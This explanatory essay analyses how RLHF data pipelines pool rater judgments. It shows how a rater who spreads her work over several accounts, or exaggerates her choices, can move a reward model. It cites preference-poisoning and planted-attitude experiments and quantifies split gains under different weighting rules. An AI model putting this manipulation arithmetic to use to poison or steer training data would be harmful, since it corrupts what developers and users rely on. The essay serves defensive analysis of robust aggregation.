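# How per-rater weighting and normalization in RLHF data pipelines reward extra accounts

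## How rater data reaches a model, and what an extra account can gain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, fit a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

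The people who make the choices mostly work online, and developers know them through their accounts. Here, a rater is a person who supplies judgments, and an account is the identity under which the pipeline stores those judgments. A rater usually has one account but may have several. If developers pool judgments by a rule that refers to accounts, such as giving each account the same weight, the number of accounts a rater has may affect how much her taste counts in the finished model.

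### From comparisons to a reward model

The basic unit of data is the comparison, a judgment that response A is better than response B. A stored comparison needs at least the prompt, the two responses and the choice. An account identifier is optional, and published descriptions of RLHF differ on whether to include one. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) treats the data as a single list of comparisons that doesn't record who made each one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) keeps a separate dataset for each of k raters, D₁ to Dₖ, and assumes for ease of notation that all the datasets are the same size. A pooling rule that refers to accounts needs this second layout. The equal-size assumption is harmless in that paper's setting, but it fails when a rater spreads her work over several accounts,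 because her one dataset becomes several smaller ones.

The next step is to fit the reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score R. Both papers link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher.

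Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. A rater who picks A adds about 0.31 to the loss, and a rater who picks B adds about 1.31, so every choice of B pushes the fit towards narrowing the gap. The developers minimize the total loss, typically by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in many small steps. They then use the fitted model's scores as the reward when they train the language model.

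### Where accounts can make a difference

The plain sum of losses does not depend on accounts, so if extra accounts change a person's influence, the cause is something the developers added before, within or after that sum.

They have several places to do so. At sign-up they decide who may open an account and what proof of identity to ask for. When they hand out work they can limit how many comparisons one account supplies. Once the judgments are in, they can rescale an account's scores to a common range, or estimate how reliable the account is and discount it accordingly. They can also put a weight on each account inside the sum:

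Total loss = Σₐ wₐ × (sum of the losses on account a's comparisons)

When every wₐ equals one, this is the plain sum again. A more drastic option is to drop the common sum, reduce each account to a single estimate of what its holder wants, and combine the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method of this type.

There are good reasons for all of these steps. Without them, a rater who works ten times as fast as her colleagues would have ten times their influence, and scores from a rater who gives only top marks can't be compared directly with scores from one who never does. But each adjustment applies to an account, although the developers intended it for a person.

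### Influence share, splitting and duplicating

A person's influence share is the fraction of the total weight in the pooled data that she controls through all her accounts. In the weighted sum above, an account's total weight is wₐ times its number of comparisons. Her influence share is the sum of these totals over her accounts, divided by the sum over all accounts.

She can use extra accounts in two ways. Splitting means dividing a fixed amount of labelling work among several accounts: 100 comparisons from one account become 50 from each of two, and she works no longer than before. Duplicating means judging the same item again through another account, which adds work as well as accounts. Duplicating can raise a person's influence even under a rule that ignores accounts entirely, simply because more judgments come from her. Splitting isolates the effect of the accounts themselves, and its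 measure is the split gain:

split gain = influence with several accounts / influence with one account, for the same total work

A split gain of two means the rater has doubled her influence without judging any more pairs. A rule is split-neutral if the split gain is always one. Whether a rule is split-neutral depends on how an account's total weight grows with the number of comparisons it submits.

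Influence share is only a proxy for effect on the model. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker who chooses well which comparisons to falsify can sometimes achieve nearly all of his goal by changing well under one per cent of them, so a small share of well-chosen comparisons may affect the model more than a large share chosen at random. The proxy is still suitable for comparing pooling rules, because splitting a person's ratings across accounts changes only the weight on their choices, not the choices themselves.

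### Who holds several accounts, and why

The best-documented cases come from the trade in annotation work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts on Outlier, a labelling platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is worth more than one registered in Kenya. The reporters posed as account holders looking for business. One Kenyan contact asked for a Spanish resident's personal details and phone number and began opening an account in that name, using a proxy service that made him appear to be connecting from a Spanish home. He said he obtained ten such accounts a day. Another contact, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

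These figures come from the traders, who have reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid one seller 100 dollars for an account and never received it, so some of the advertised accounts probably do not exist. The method is still plausible, because Outlier ties each account to a real identity document, phone number and tax number, and the scheme gets all of these from a real person who then lets somebody else do the work. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly and pointed to its identity verification and fraud detection. Several people also sometimes share one account, with members of a family taking turns.

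These people wanted money, and nothing in the investigation suggests that any of them cared what the resulting model would say. Someone who wants more pay looks for accounts with high rates and plenty of tasks, and doesn't care how much weight developers later give her comparisons, while someone who wants to steer the model does care about that weight and may be willing to work for nothing.

It is harder to document that paid raters want to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they do, and suggest that raters might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour, but this is a hypothesis in a theoretical paper. The closest thing to an admission comes from recent reporting on OpenAI's contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors had lost their work for handing it over to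 AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays from the same reporting the account of another contractor, who had trained models for several firms and sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. This was deliberate distortion, and it earned the contractor nothing extra. It falls short of a plan to move a model in a chosen direction, and there is no mention of a second account.

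Public votes give clearer examples of people with a stake in the result. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the worldwide poll to name the "New Seven Wonders of the World". Anyone with an e-mail address could vote online. The organizers also sold additional votes, but using a second e-mail address was a much cheaper way to get one. Some of the vote counts were unreasonably large. Public websites where volunteers rate language models are closer to this poll than to Outlier, because volunteers are unpaid and so wages can't explain why anyone would want another account.

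From here on, "gain" means influence on the trained model, and wages drop out.

### Sybil attacks and false names

Two fields came to the problem of multiple identities separately and gave it different names. Computer security calls it a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which credits his Microsoft colleague Brian Zill with suggesting it. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, which protect data by keeping copies on several machines that are supposed to belong to different owners. The protection fails if one owner can pose as many. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always present more than one, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

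His first lemma applies to labelling with little change. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant whom the system must admit can present ρ identities. On a labelling platform, the scarce resource is working time. If the platform accepts any account that delivers 20 comparisons, a rater who can deliver 100 can run five accounts. The general impossibility result applies less well, since a labelling company issues the accounts and is itself a central authority. The company's difficulty is practical, as the Outlier trade illustrates.

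Economists and computer scientists who design auctions and elections call the use of multiple identities by one participant false-name manipulation. Conitzer and Yokoo trace the concept to combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on bundles of items and can sometimes get a bundle for less by bidding on its parts under different names. They doubt that screening alone can solve the problem. Tests that separate humans from machines may stop a program from opening thousands of accounts, but a person can still open a handful by hand, which may be enough to manipulate a vote or a rating system. They therefore assume that people can participate more than once, and ask which rules would remove the incentive to do so.

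This calls for a stronger property than the strategyproofness that theorists usually ask for. A rule is strategyproof if no one gains by misreporting her preferences through her one account, and false-name-proof if no one gains by using more than one account, whatever the others report. (The usual formal definition of false-name-proofness also includes strategyproofness.) Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option win, but it is not false-name-proof. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, one voter prefers A and two prefer B, so B wins. If A's supporter creates two more accounts and votes her true preference with all three, A wins by three to two.

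The same gap exists in RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if, whatever data the others submit, a rater can expect to like the resulting model at least as much when she answers honestly as when she answers according to other preferences. The number of raters, k, is fixed in advance, so this guarantee covers what a person puts into her dataset Dᵢ but does not protect against one person supplying several datasets, such as D₃, D₇ and D₈.

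A single vote cannot be split, so the voter in the example duplicated hers by answering the same question three times. False-name-proofness has to hold against duplication too, which makes it more demanding than split-neutrality, and voting rules that achieve it are much less responsive to what voters want.

### Ten raters and one split

One example illustrates all the pooling rules. Ten raters supply 100 comparisons each, 1,000 in total. If every comparison has the same weight and every rater uses one account, each rater has an influence share of 10%. Now the tenth rater splits her 100 comparisons evenly among five accounts, judging the same pairs and making the same choices. The other nine raters change nothing, and nobody notices that the five accounts belong to one person. The developers now have 14 accounts, nine with 100 comparisons and five with 20.

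Suppose that every comparison sets a short answer against a long one, and that the reward model scores answers on length alone. Nine raters pick the short answer half the time, and the tenth always picks it. If her comparisons carry 10% of the total weight, short answers win 55% of the weighted comparisons (half of the other 90%, plus her 10%), and the Bradley-Terry fit puts them ahead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. If her share is 20%, they win 60%, and the lead is about 0.41. In general, a share of s produces a lead of ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)), which is close to 2s while s is small, so doubling a small share roughly doubles her effect on the scores. How far the language model then moves towards short answers depends on how hard the developers train it against those scores.

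The example uses ten raters to keep the arithmetic simple, but real pools are much larger. International Business Times mentions OpenAI projects with more than 10,000 contractors, where one person with an average workload would start with a share of about 0.01%. The example also leaves out the cost of opening accounts. Prices on the Outlier market show that this cost is real, though modest compared with what some of those accounts can earn.

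For each pooling rule, the split gain is the tenth rater's share of influence when they submit the same 100 comparisons through five accounts, divided by their original 10% share. If the share stays at 10%, the split gain is one and the rater gains nothing from the extra accounts. If it rises to 20%, the split gain is two. The maximum is ten, at which point the other nine raters would have no influence.

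## Counting every comparison equally

By default, RLHF leaves accounts out of the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the standard objective as an unweighted average of losses over n comparisons, with no term for the person who chose. This average is the sum of the losses divided by n, so the same reward model minimizes both.

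Under this rule, the tenth rater's five accounts supply 5 × 20 = 100 of the 1,000 comparisons. Her share is still 10%, however she divides the work. The loss contains the same 1,000 terms, so the fitted reward model also stays the same, apart from chance differences such as the order of the data. Short answers still lead by 0.20 points.

If she judges her 100 pairs again through a second account, her share rises to 200 of 1,100 comparisons (18.2%). She would get the same share by judging 100 new pairs through her first account, so the second account helps only if the platform limits how many pairs one account may judge.

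Such a limit is natural when developers want several opinions on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using those opinions. The standard one is to store the majority vote as a single comparison, and the alternative is to treat every label as its own training instance. Splitting gains nothing under either method, since each pair still receives the same votes, but the effect of duplicating depends on the method. Suppose three raters judge a pair and the vote is two to one. If the outvoted rater labels the pair again from two more accounts, her share of its labels rises from one third to three fifths when every label is kept, whereas under majority voting she reverses the stored result. Disagreement is common enough for this to matter, as Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in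 another.

### Which weights leave nothing to gain

Suppose now that the developers do weight accounts, but only by volume. Let f(m) be the total weight of an account that supplied m comparisons, and let W be the total weight of everybody else's accounts. A rater with m comparisons in one account has the share

f(m) / (f(m) + W)

If she divides them between two accounts, with a comparisons in one and b in the other, her share becomes

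(f(a) + f(b)) / (f(a) + f(b) + W)

W is the same in both expressions because every other account's weight depends only on that account's volume. Both expressions have the form x / (x + W), which rises with x. So she gains from the split if f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a + b), and loses if it is smaller.

So splitting never raises a rater's total if f(a + b) ≥ f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. This also holds for splits into more than two accounts, since any such split is a series of two-way splits, none of which raises her total. If the inequality fails for some a and b, a rater with a + b comparisons gains by putting a of them in one account and b in another.

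Merging is the reverse, as when two raters with the same taste put their work into one account. It never increases the raters' total weight if f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b) for all a and b.

For neither splitting nor merging accounts to give an advantage, f(a + b) must always equal f(a) + f(b). Setting b = 1 gives f(a + 1) = f(a) + f(1), so each further comparison adds the same amount, and f(m) = m × f(1). The constant f(1) cancels out of every share. Weighting by volume, as the plain sum does, is therefore the only rule of this type that is neutral to both splitting and merging.

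If the weight per comparison, f(m)/m, falls as m grows, each comparison counts for more in a small account than in a large one, so a rater always gains total weight by splitting their comparisons across several accounts. This is true even if the decline is slight.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) proved a more general version for Bitcoin. Miners contribute computing power under public keys, the protocol divides a reward among the keys, and a miner can create as many keys as she likes. Chen and colleagues allowed a key's reward to depend on everyone's contributions, which would cover, for example, a discount that starts at the pool's average. They showed that only the proportional rule treats all keys alike, pays out the whole reward, and gives miners no reason to split or merge keys.

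Their proof starts from a pool in which every key contributes one unit, so equal treatment requires equal rewards. It then compares a key that contributes h units with h keys that contribute one unit each. If the large key earned more than its proportional share, the owners of the small keys would gain by merging them, and if it earned less, its owner would gain by splitting it. Bitcoin's designers could also use other rules if they held back part of the reward, but developers who weight comparisons can't do this because influence shares always add up to one.

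### Square roots and squares

Chen and colleagues give two rules that pass one half of the test and fail the other. The first makes the reward proportional to the square root of the contribution. In a labelling pipeline, people who did more work would have more influence, but with diminishing returns, which would look like a sensible compromise.

With f(m) = √m, each of the ten raters has a weight of √100 = 10 and a share of 10%. When the tenth rater splits her work equally among five accounts, each account has a weight of √20, or about 4.47, for a total of about 22.4. The other nine raters still have a total weight of 90, so her share rises to 22.4/112.4, or about 19.9%, a split gain of 1.99. The lead of short answers rises from 0.20 to 0.40 points. In general, splitting her work equally among k accounts multiplies her total weight by √k. With the maximum of 100 accounts, each making one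 comparison, her share is 52.6%.

Setting f(m) = m² has the opposite effect, penalizing splitting and rewarding merging. The same five-way split cuts her share to about 2.2%, but two raters who merge their accounts hold a third of the total, up from a fifth combined.

| Weight of an account | One rater, one account | Same rater, five accounts | Two raters, separate accounts | Same two raters, one account |
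|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| √m | 10% | 19.9% | 20% | 15.0% |
| m² | 10% | 2.2% | 20% | 33.3% |

### What a labelling share buys

So far a share is only a fraction of a sum. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, connect it to what people get from the finished model. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Call rater n's list of weights θₙ. For a question z with two possible responses, let α_z be the features of the first minus the features of the second. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α_z·θ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The impact of the model is

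ψ(θ) = average over questions of α_z × (σ(α_z·θ) − ½)

The impact ψ(θ) measures how much more the model favours each feature than a coin toss would. Rater n's welfare, relative to the same baseline, is θₙ·ψ(θ), so two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater.

Now let λₙ be rater n's share of the labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

ψ(pooled model) = Σₙ λₙ ψ(θₙ)

In words, the impact of the pooled model is the average of the impacts that each rater's own model would have, weighted by labelling share. (Drawing a labeller at random for each question, in proportion to these shares, and following her choice gives the same expected impact.)

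The gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum, so the model's predicted choices match the raters' actual choices on average, feature by feature. The actual choices are a mixture of the individual raters' choices in the proportions λₙ. Subtracting the coin toss from both sides gives the identity.

In the running example, shortness is the only feature, and the two answers differ by one on it. Nine raters choose at random and have zero impact. The tenth always picks the short answer and has an impact of ½. The pooled impact is 10% of ½, or 0.05, which matches short answers winning 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the tenth rater's share of the comparisons doubles, her contribution to the pooled impact doubles. If she splits her 10% across five accounts with 2% each, their contributions add up to the same 0.05.

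The identity holds only if utilities are linear in fixed features, the questions come in the same mix in training and in use, each rater's share of the labelling is the same on every question, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested linearity on four datasets of human choices by adding squared terms to the model. This clearly improved the model only for decisions about kidney allocation. For 2,387 annotators' preferences over language-model responses, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.3% but the probability estimates got worse. Linearity seems a tolerable approximation there, though the test used only 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

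The assumption that each rater has the same share on every question is probably less realistic. A company that sends all its Norwegian prompts to two people gives each of them about half the influence on Norwegian answers, however small their share of the whole dataset. The more general form of the result allows for this by using a separate share for each question.

The identity also assumes that the finished model picks each answer as often as the pooled raters did. In the running example, the other nine raters cancel out, so a model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would give short answers every time, even if the tenth rater's share were 1%. Harder optimization can therefore let a rater with a small share decide which answer the model gives.

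### Exaggeration still pays

A rule that is neutral to extra accounts may still not be strategyproof, because a rater can gain influence by exaggerating her preferences. Suppose the tenth rater mildly prefers short answers and would honestly pick them 70% of the time. Her honest labels contribute 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02 to the pooled impact. If she always picks the short answer, she contributes 0.05, which is 2.5 times as much, with the same 100 comparisons and one account.

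Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds for every rater with a positive labelling share, barring exact ties. Such a rater always does better by exaggerating the strength of her preferences than by answering honestly, and she can always gain a little more by exaggerating further. This is because the pooled model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses. In the limit where raters always chose the response they preferred, however slight the preference, they could not exaggerate and the rule would be strategyproof. Real raters are less consistent than that. In the kidney data, people who saw the same comparison again changed their answer 6.9% of the time.

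Extra accounts add nothing to this manipulation, since a share of 10% can never contribute more than 10% of ½.

### How small a share has moved a model

Experiments on corrupted preference data suggest that a share of the comparisons can have more influence than the identity implies. Apart from their most extreme case, Wu and colleagues (2024) often needed to corrupt between 1% and 10% of the comparisons to succeed almost every time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) covers a case in which one preference pair in ten, the same share as the tenth rater's, favoured a particular attitude. The models were trained with direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They preferred the planted response on nearly all of the altered pairs. These pairs came from the training data, so the figure partly reflects memorization,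 but the planted attitude also became more common on prompts that the models had not seen.

The tenth rater's 10% moved the result only from 50% to 55%. This effect was probably smaller than the one in the experiment because nine other people were judging the same feature, while the experiment's untouched pairs probably had little to do with the planted attitude. A rater's influence depends on her share of the comparisons relevant to her concern, and for a narrow concern that may be nearly all of them.

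Theory gives some support for measuring influence by share. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show for a simple class of models that each reversed label shifts the training gradient by a fixed, bounded amount. The number of reversals must therefore grow at least in proportion to the gradient the attacker has to cancel, which is usually larger for targets further from what the honest data support. They also report an earlier result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. As the dataset grows, such an attacker needs more comparisons, but the same share, to have the same effect. The effect may not increase linearly with the share, however. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a finding from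 PoisonBench, a set of tests for such attacks, that the effect on behaviour is log-linear in the corrupted share.

### The price: one person can hold half the weight

Suppose the tenth rater supplies 1,000 comparisons while the other nine still supply 100 each. She now accounts for 52.6% of the 1,900 comparisons. Short answers win 76% of the comparisons and lead by 1.17 points, although nine of the ten raters have no preference for them.

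Whether this is a defect depends on why the developers ask people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority as representatives of the public. If they are extending the developers' judgment, someone who applies the guidelines well 1,000 times has arguably earned the weight of 1,000 comparisons. Her 52.6% is much harder to defend if the raters represent the public. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, and derives it from the group being a random or representative sample. He also notes that technical reports often don't fully state the reasons for such design choices.

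Uneven workloads do not always change the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one summary of annotators' answers twice, first weighting each pair equally and then weighting each annotator equally, and the two versions differ by less than one point in every category. However, this is a descriptive statistic, and the annotators who labelled the most pairs may have had ordinary tastes.

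If a labeller with unusual tastes makes 1,000 comparisons and nine others make 100 each, no weight function can reduce her share of the total weight below 52.6% without rewarding extra accounts. Let f(n) be the weight of an account with n comparisons. If splitting an account never increases its total weight, f(1,000) must be at least 10 × f(100), so her share is at least 10/19, or 52.6%. Weighting each account by the square of its number of comparisons gives her 91.7%. Using the square root reduces her share to 26.0%, but only if she keeps one account. If she splits her work into ten accounts of 100 comparisons, she has ten of 19 equal accounts and her share returns to 52.6%. The same split gives her 52.6% under any rule that weights accounts by volume alone, including a cap on the comparisons counted per account. With 1,000 accounts of one comparison each, the square root would give her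 91.7%.

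## Giving every rater equal weight

Developers can cut the 1,000-comparison rater's share of the total weight from 52.6% to 10% by weighting every rater equally, however much each one labels. This makes most sense if the raters are meant to represent a wider public, because having more time to label doesn't make someone's taste more typical.

### How unevenly raters contribute

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators for the published version of the dataset. If both figures describe the same pool, each of the 20 supplied 4% of the data on average, and each of the other 95 about 0.2%. Equal weight would cut the combined share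 of the 20 from 80% to 17%. However, nobody can apply equal weights to the published data, because it isn't broken down by annotator.

Volunteer projects have the same problem. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with more than 13,500 contributors, but warns that a small number of power users supplied a significant proportion of it, which may bias the data. The site awarded points for completed tasks and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which probably encouraged heavy use. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the 1.26 million votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The study counted voters by an identifier derived from a network address, which matches a person only roughly. Heavy voters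 don't necessarily have unusual opinions. The study's main finding was that voters rejected both answers from the same unchanged models more often over time, and removing the most active 1% lowered the increase in the rejection rate only from 1.71 to 1.65 percentage points a month.

Contributions can also be fairly even. The dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators, with a mean of 65 each and a median of 67. *3D Arena* (2025), which describes a public site for rating computer-generated 3D objects, reports a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2, and interprets this as a sign of broad participation. But 3.7% of the site's users cast more than 50 votes each, together accounting for at least 12% of all votes.

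### The weighted loss

To equalize raters, developers can divide each account's loss by its number of comparisons, m:

Total loss = Σₐ (1/mₐ) × (sum of the losses on account a's comparisons)

Under equal weighting, each account contributes its average loss, so its comparisons have a total weight of one. In the impact identity of Wojtowicz and colleagues, equal shares replace the labelling shares, and the pooled model's impact becomes the simple average of the impacts the raters' individual models would have.

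Developers already make a similar adjustment for prompts. The 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Prompts with more responses would otherwise have dominated the loss, so OpenAI averaged the comparisons within each prompt. This is safe because the developers choose the number of responses, and a labeller gains nothing from it. Giving every account equal weight is less safe because raters have some control over how many accounts they hold.

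Equal weight also makes the estimate noisier. In the pool where one rater made 1,000 comparisons and nine made 100 each, each of the prolific rater's judgments counts a tenth as much as anyone else's. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,900 comparisons are then equivalent to about 1,099 equally weighted ones.

A platform can also equalize raters by controlling who gets each query. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses a theoretical model in which an annotator is drawn uniformly at random for each query, so everyone has the same expected share and no weights are needed. If a platform drew accounts this way, a person with five accounts would receive, on average, five times as many queries as someone with one. She would gain the same share as under the weighted loss, but she would have to answer the extra queries.

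### What five accounts gain

Under the weighted loss, the tenth rater can increase her share of the total weight without doing extra work. When each of the ten raters has one account, each rater has a weight of 1 and each comparison has a weight of 1/100. If the tenth rater splits her 100 comparisons evenly across five accounts, each of her comparisons has a weight of 1/20, five times its previous weight, and her accounts have a total weight of 5 out of 14. Her share rises from 10% to 35.7%, a split gain of 3.57. Short answers then win 67.9% of the weighted comparisons instead of 55%, and their lead in the reward model grows from 0.20 to 0.75 points.

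In a pool of n raters where only one of them splits, using k accounts, that rater has

share = k / (n − 1 + k)

split gain = kn / (n − 1 + k)

As a rater's number of accounts, k, grows, her share of the total weight approaches one and the split gain approaches n. Each account needs at least one comparison, so k can't exceed the number of comparisons she makes.

| Accounts (k) | Share among 10 raters | Split gain | Share among 10,000 raters | Split gain |
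|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 | 18.2% | 1.82 | 0.02% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 35.7% | 3.57 | 0.05% | 5.00 |
| 9 | 50% | 5 | 0.09% | 8.99 |
| 100 | 91.7% | 9.17 | 0.99% | 99.0 |

In a large pool, the split gain is therefore almost equal to the number of accounts. The rater's share is still small unless she can open a number of accounts comparable to the size of the whole pool. But a narrow topic may have only a handful of raters, as in the left half of the table.

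The rule fails the weight-function test about as badly as a rule can, since f(m) = 1 for every m and two accounts always weigh twice as much as one. A rater's total share doesn't depend on how she divides her work among her accounts. If the tenth rater leaves 96 comparisons in her first account and puts one in each of four others, her share is still 35.7%. But the four single comparisons have a weight of one each, 100 times as much as any comparison from the other nine raters, and together they hold 28.6% of the total. She can choose which four judgments get this weight, which may well help her more than an even split would, given how much Wu and colleagues' attacker gained from choosing his comparisons well.

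Requiring a minimum number of comparisons per account would limit how many accounts one rater can use. If the pipeline ignores accounts with fewer than 20 comparisons, a rater who makes 100 can split them across at most five accounts that count, or two if the minimum is 50. But the minimum also excludes honest people who contribute little, who are the majority on public sites. On *3D Arena*, a minimum of 11 votes would exclude 61.6% of users.

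### Pluralistic leaderboards

Some designers want, beyond equal weight for individuals, a guarantee that the result will reflect the preferences of any group above a certain size. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) develops such a guarantee for rankings of finished language models. These rankings don't train a model, but producing them involves the same problem of pooling people's preferences, with models in place of responses.

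They criticize LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which fits a single Bradley-Terry score per model to everyone's votes. They give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In another, tastes are more mixed, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same percentages in every pairwise comparison, so the Bradley-Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top in both. Everyone in the second population therefore finds their favourite in the top three, while 40% of users in the first find their three least favourite models there.

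Haghtalab and colleagues propose a remedy called local stability, a property from the theory of committee elections. A set of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to every model in the set. The top three in the first population fail this test because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. A ranking is locally stable if its top k models pass this test for every k.

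The mechanism draws users at random and asks each of them a series of comparisons, choosing the questions based on earlier answers. Its calculations then use fractions of users, so someone who answers 95 questions counts as much as someone who answers five. It builds the set of models in rounds. After each round, it sets aside the users whom the chosen models represent well enough and chooses the next models for the rest.

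The proven guarantee is weaker than local stability. With high probability, the fraction of users who prefer some excluded model to the whole set is at most about 16/k. This bound is informative only when k exceeds 16, since a fraction can't be larger than one. To turn sets into a ranking, the mechanism selects sets of increasing size and lists their models in that order, which multiplies the bound by at least four. The resulting bound, at least 64/k, is uninformative for a leaderboard of 20 models because it is still above one.

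The practical case therefore rests on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 top-rated models from an LMArena dataset and generated artificial users around 20 typical rankings, one for each of the largest prompt categories. They repeated this at three levels of variation within the categories. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five at the lowest level, and for the top five at the middle level. Failing for the top five means that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred some lower-ranked model to all five. Two versions of the new mechanism passed at every cutoff and every level. In example runs, the version with the proven guarantee sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons each. A simpler version without a strong guarantee sampled 74,150 users, with a median of five.

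### What a bloc of accounts could claim

This model draws each user independently from a fixed population, so a person can't appear under several names. A real site can only draw accounts. We can work out from the definition of local stability what it would then give a bloc of accounts, but this extends the model and is not a result that Haghtalab and colleagues prove.

Suppose that one person controls s accounts, all of which report the same favourite, and that there are N other accounts. If the bloc makes up more than 1/k of all accounts, a locally stable top k must include its favourite. The condition is

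s / (N + s) > 1/k, or equivalently s > N / (k − 1)

In the running example, N is nine. With one account, the tenth rater makes up 10% of the users, which is more than one eleventh, so her favourite is guaranteed only a place in the top 11. With five accounts, she makes up 35.7%, which is more than a third, so her favourite must be in the top three. If the mechanism achieves only γ/k instead of 1/k, both positions move down by a factor of about γ, but their ratio stays close to the split gain.

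On a large site, securing a high position would take many accounts. Against 100,000 honest accounts, a guaranteed place in the top five takes 25,001 accounts, and a place in the top 20 takes 5,264. But each account does little work, because only those the mechanism draws have to answer comparisons, and in the example run of the simpler version half of them answered at most five.

A smaller bloc may also benefit from the rounds. According to the proof, unrepresented users make up at most about a quarter of the population after one round and about a sixteenth after two. If a bloc with 5% of the accounts is still unrepresented after each of these rounds, it makes up at least 20% of the users the mechanism chooses for in the second round and at least 80% in the third. The design is meant to give a real 5% minority this growing share. But one person with 5,000 accounts can give exactly the same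 answers as 5,000 people who agree, so the mechanism has to treat them alike.

### Proportional answers and manipulation

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply a similar idea to a language model's answers. (NLHF is a variant of RLHF based on game theory.) They want the model to give each answer in rough proportion to the number of people who like it best, rather than always giving the higher-scoring answer even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

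Pooled comparisons don't reveal these proportions, but they do set an upper limit on each one. Let wᵢ be the fraction of raters whose favourite is answer i, and let uᵢ be the answer's win rate against its strongest opponent. Raters whose favourite is i choose it every time, so wᵢ can't be larger than uᵢ. The proposed rule selects answer i with probability uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ.

Now suppose that everyone whose favourite is answer k agrees to lie. They already choose k in every comparison, so they can't raise uₖ. They can lower the win rates of other answers, but each of those answers keeps at least the votes of its own supporters, so the other win rates still add up to at least 1 − wₖ. It follows that

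probability of answer k ≤ uₖ / (uₖ + 1 − wₖ) ≤ (1 + wₖ) / 2

A group of 10% can therefore never push its favourite above 55%, whatever it reports. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a single group gained an average of 6.1 percentage points by manipulation under standard RLHF, and less than 0.1 under a version of the new rule that leans towards majority favourites. Kim and colleagues add that their condition limits how over-represented a group can become, but doesn't remove an individual's incentive to misreport.

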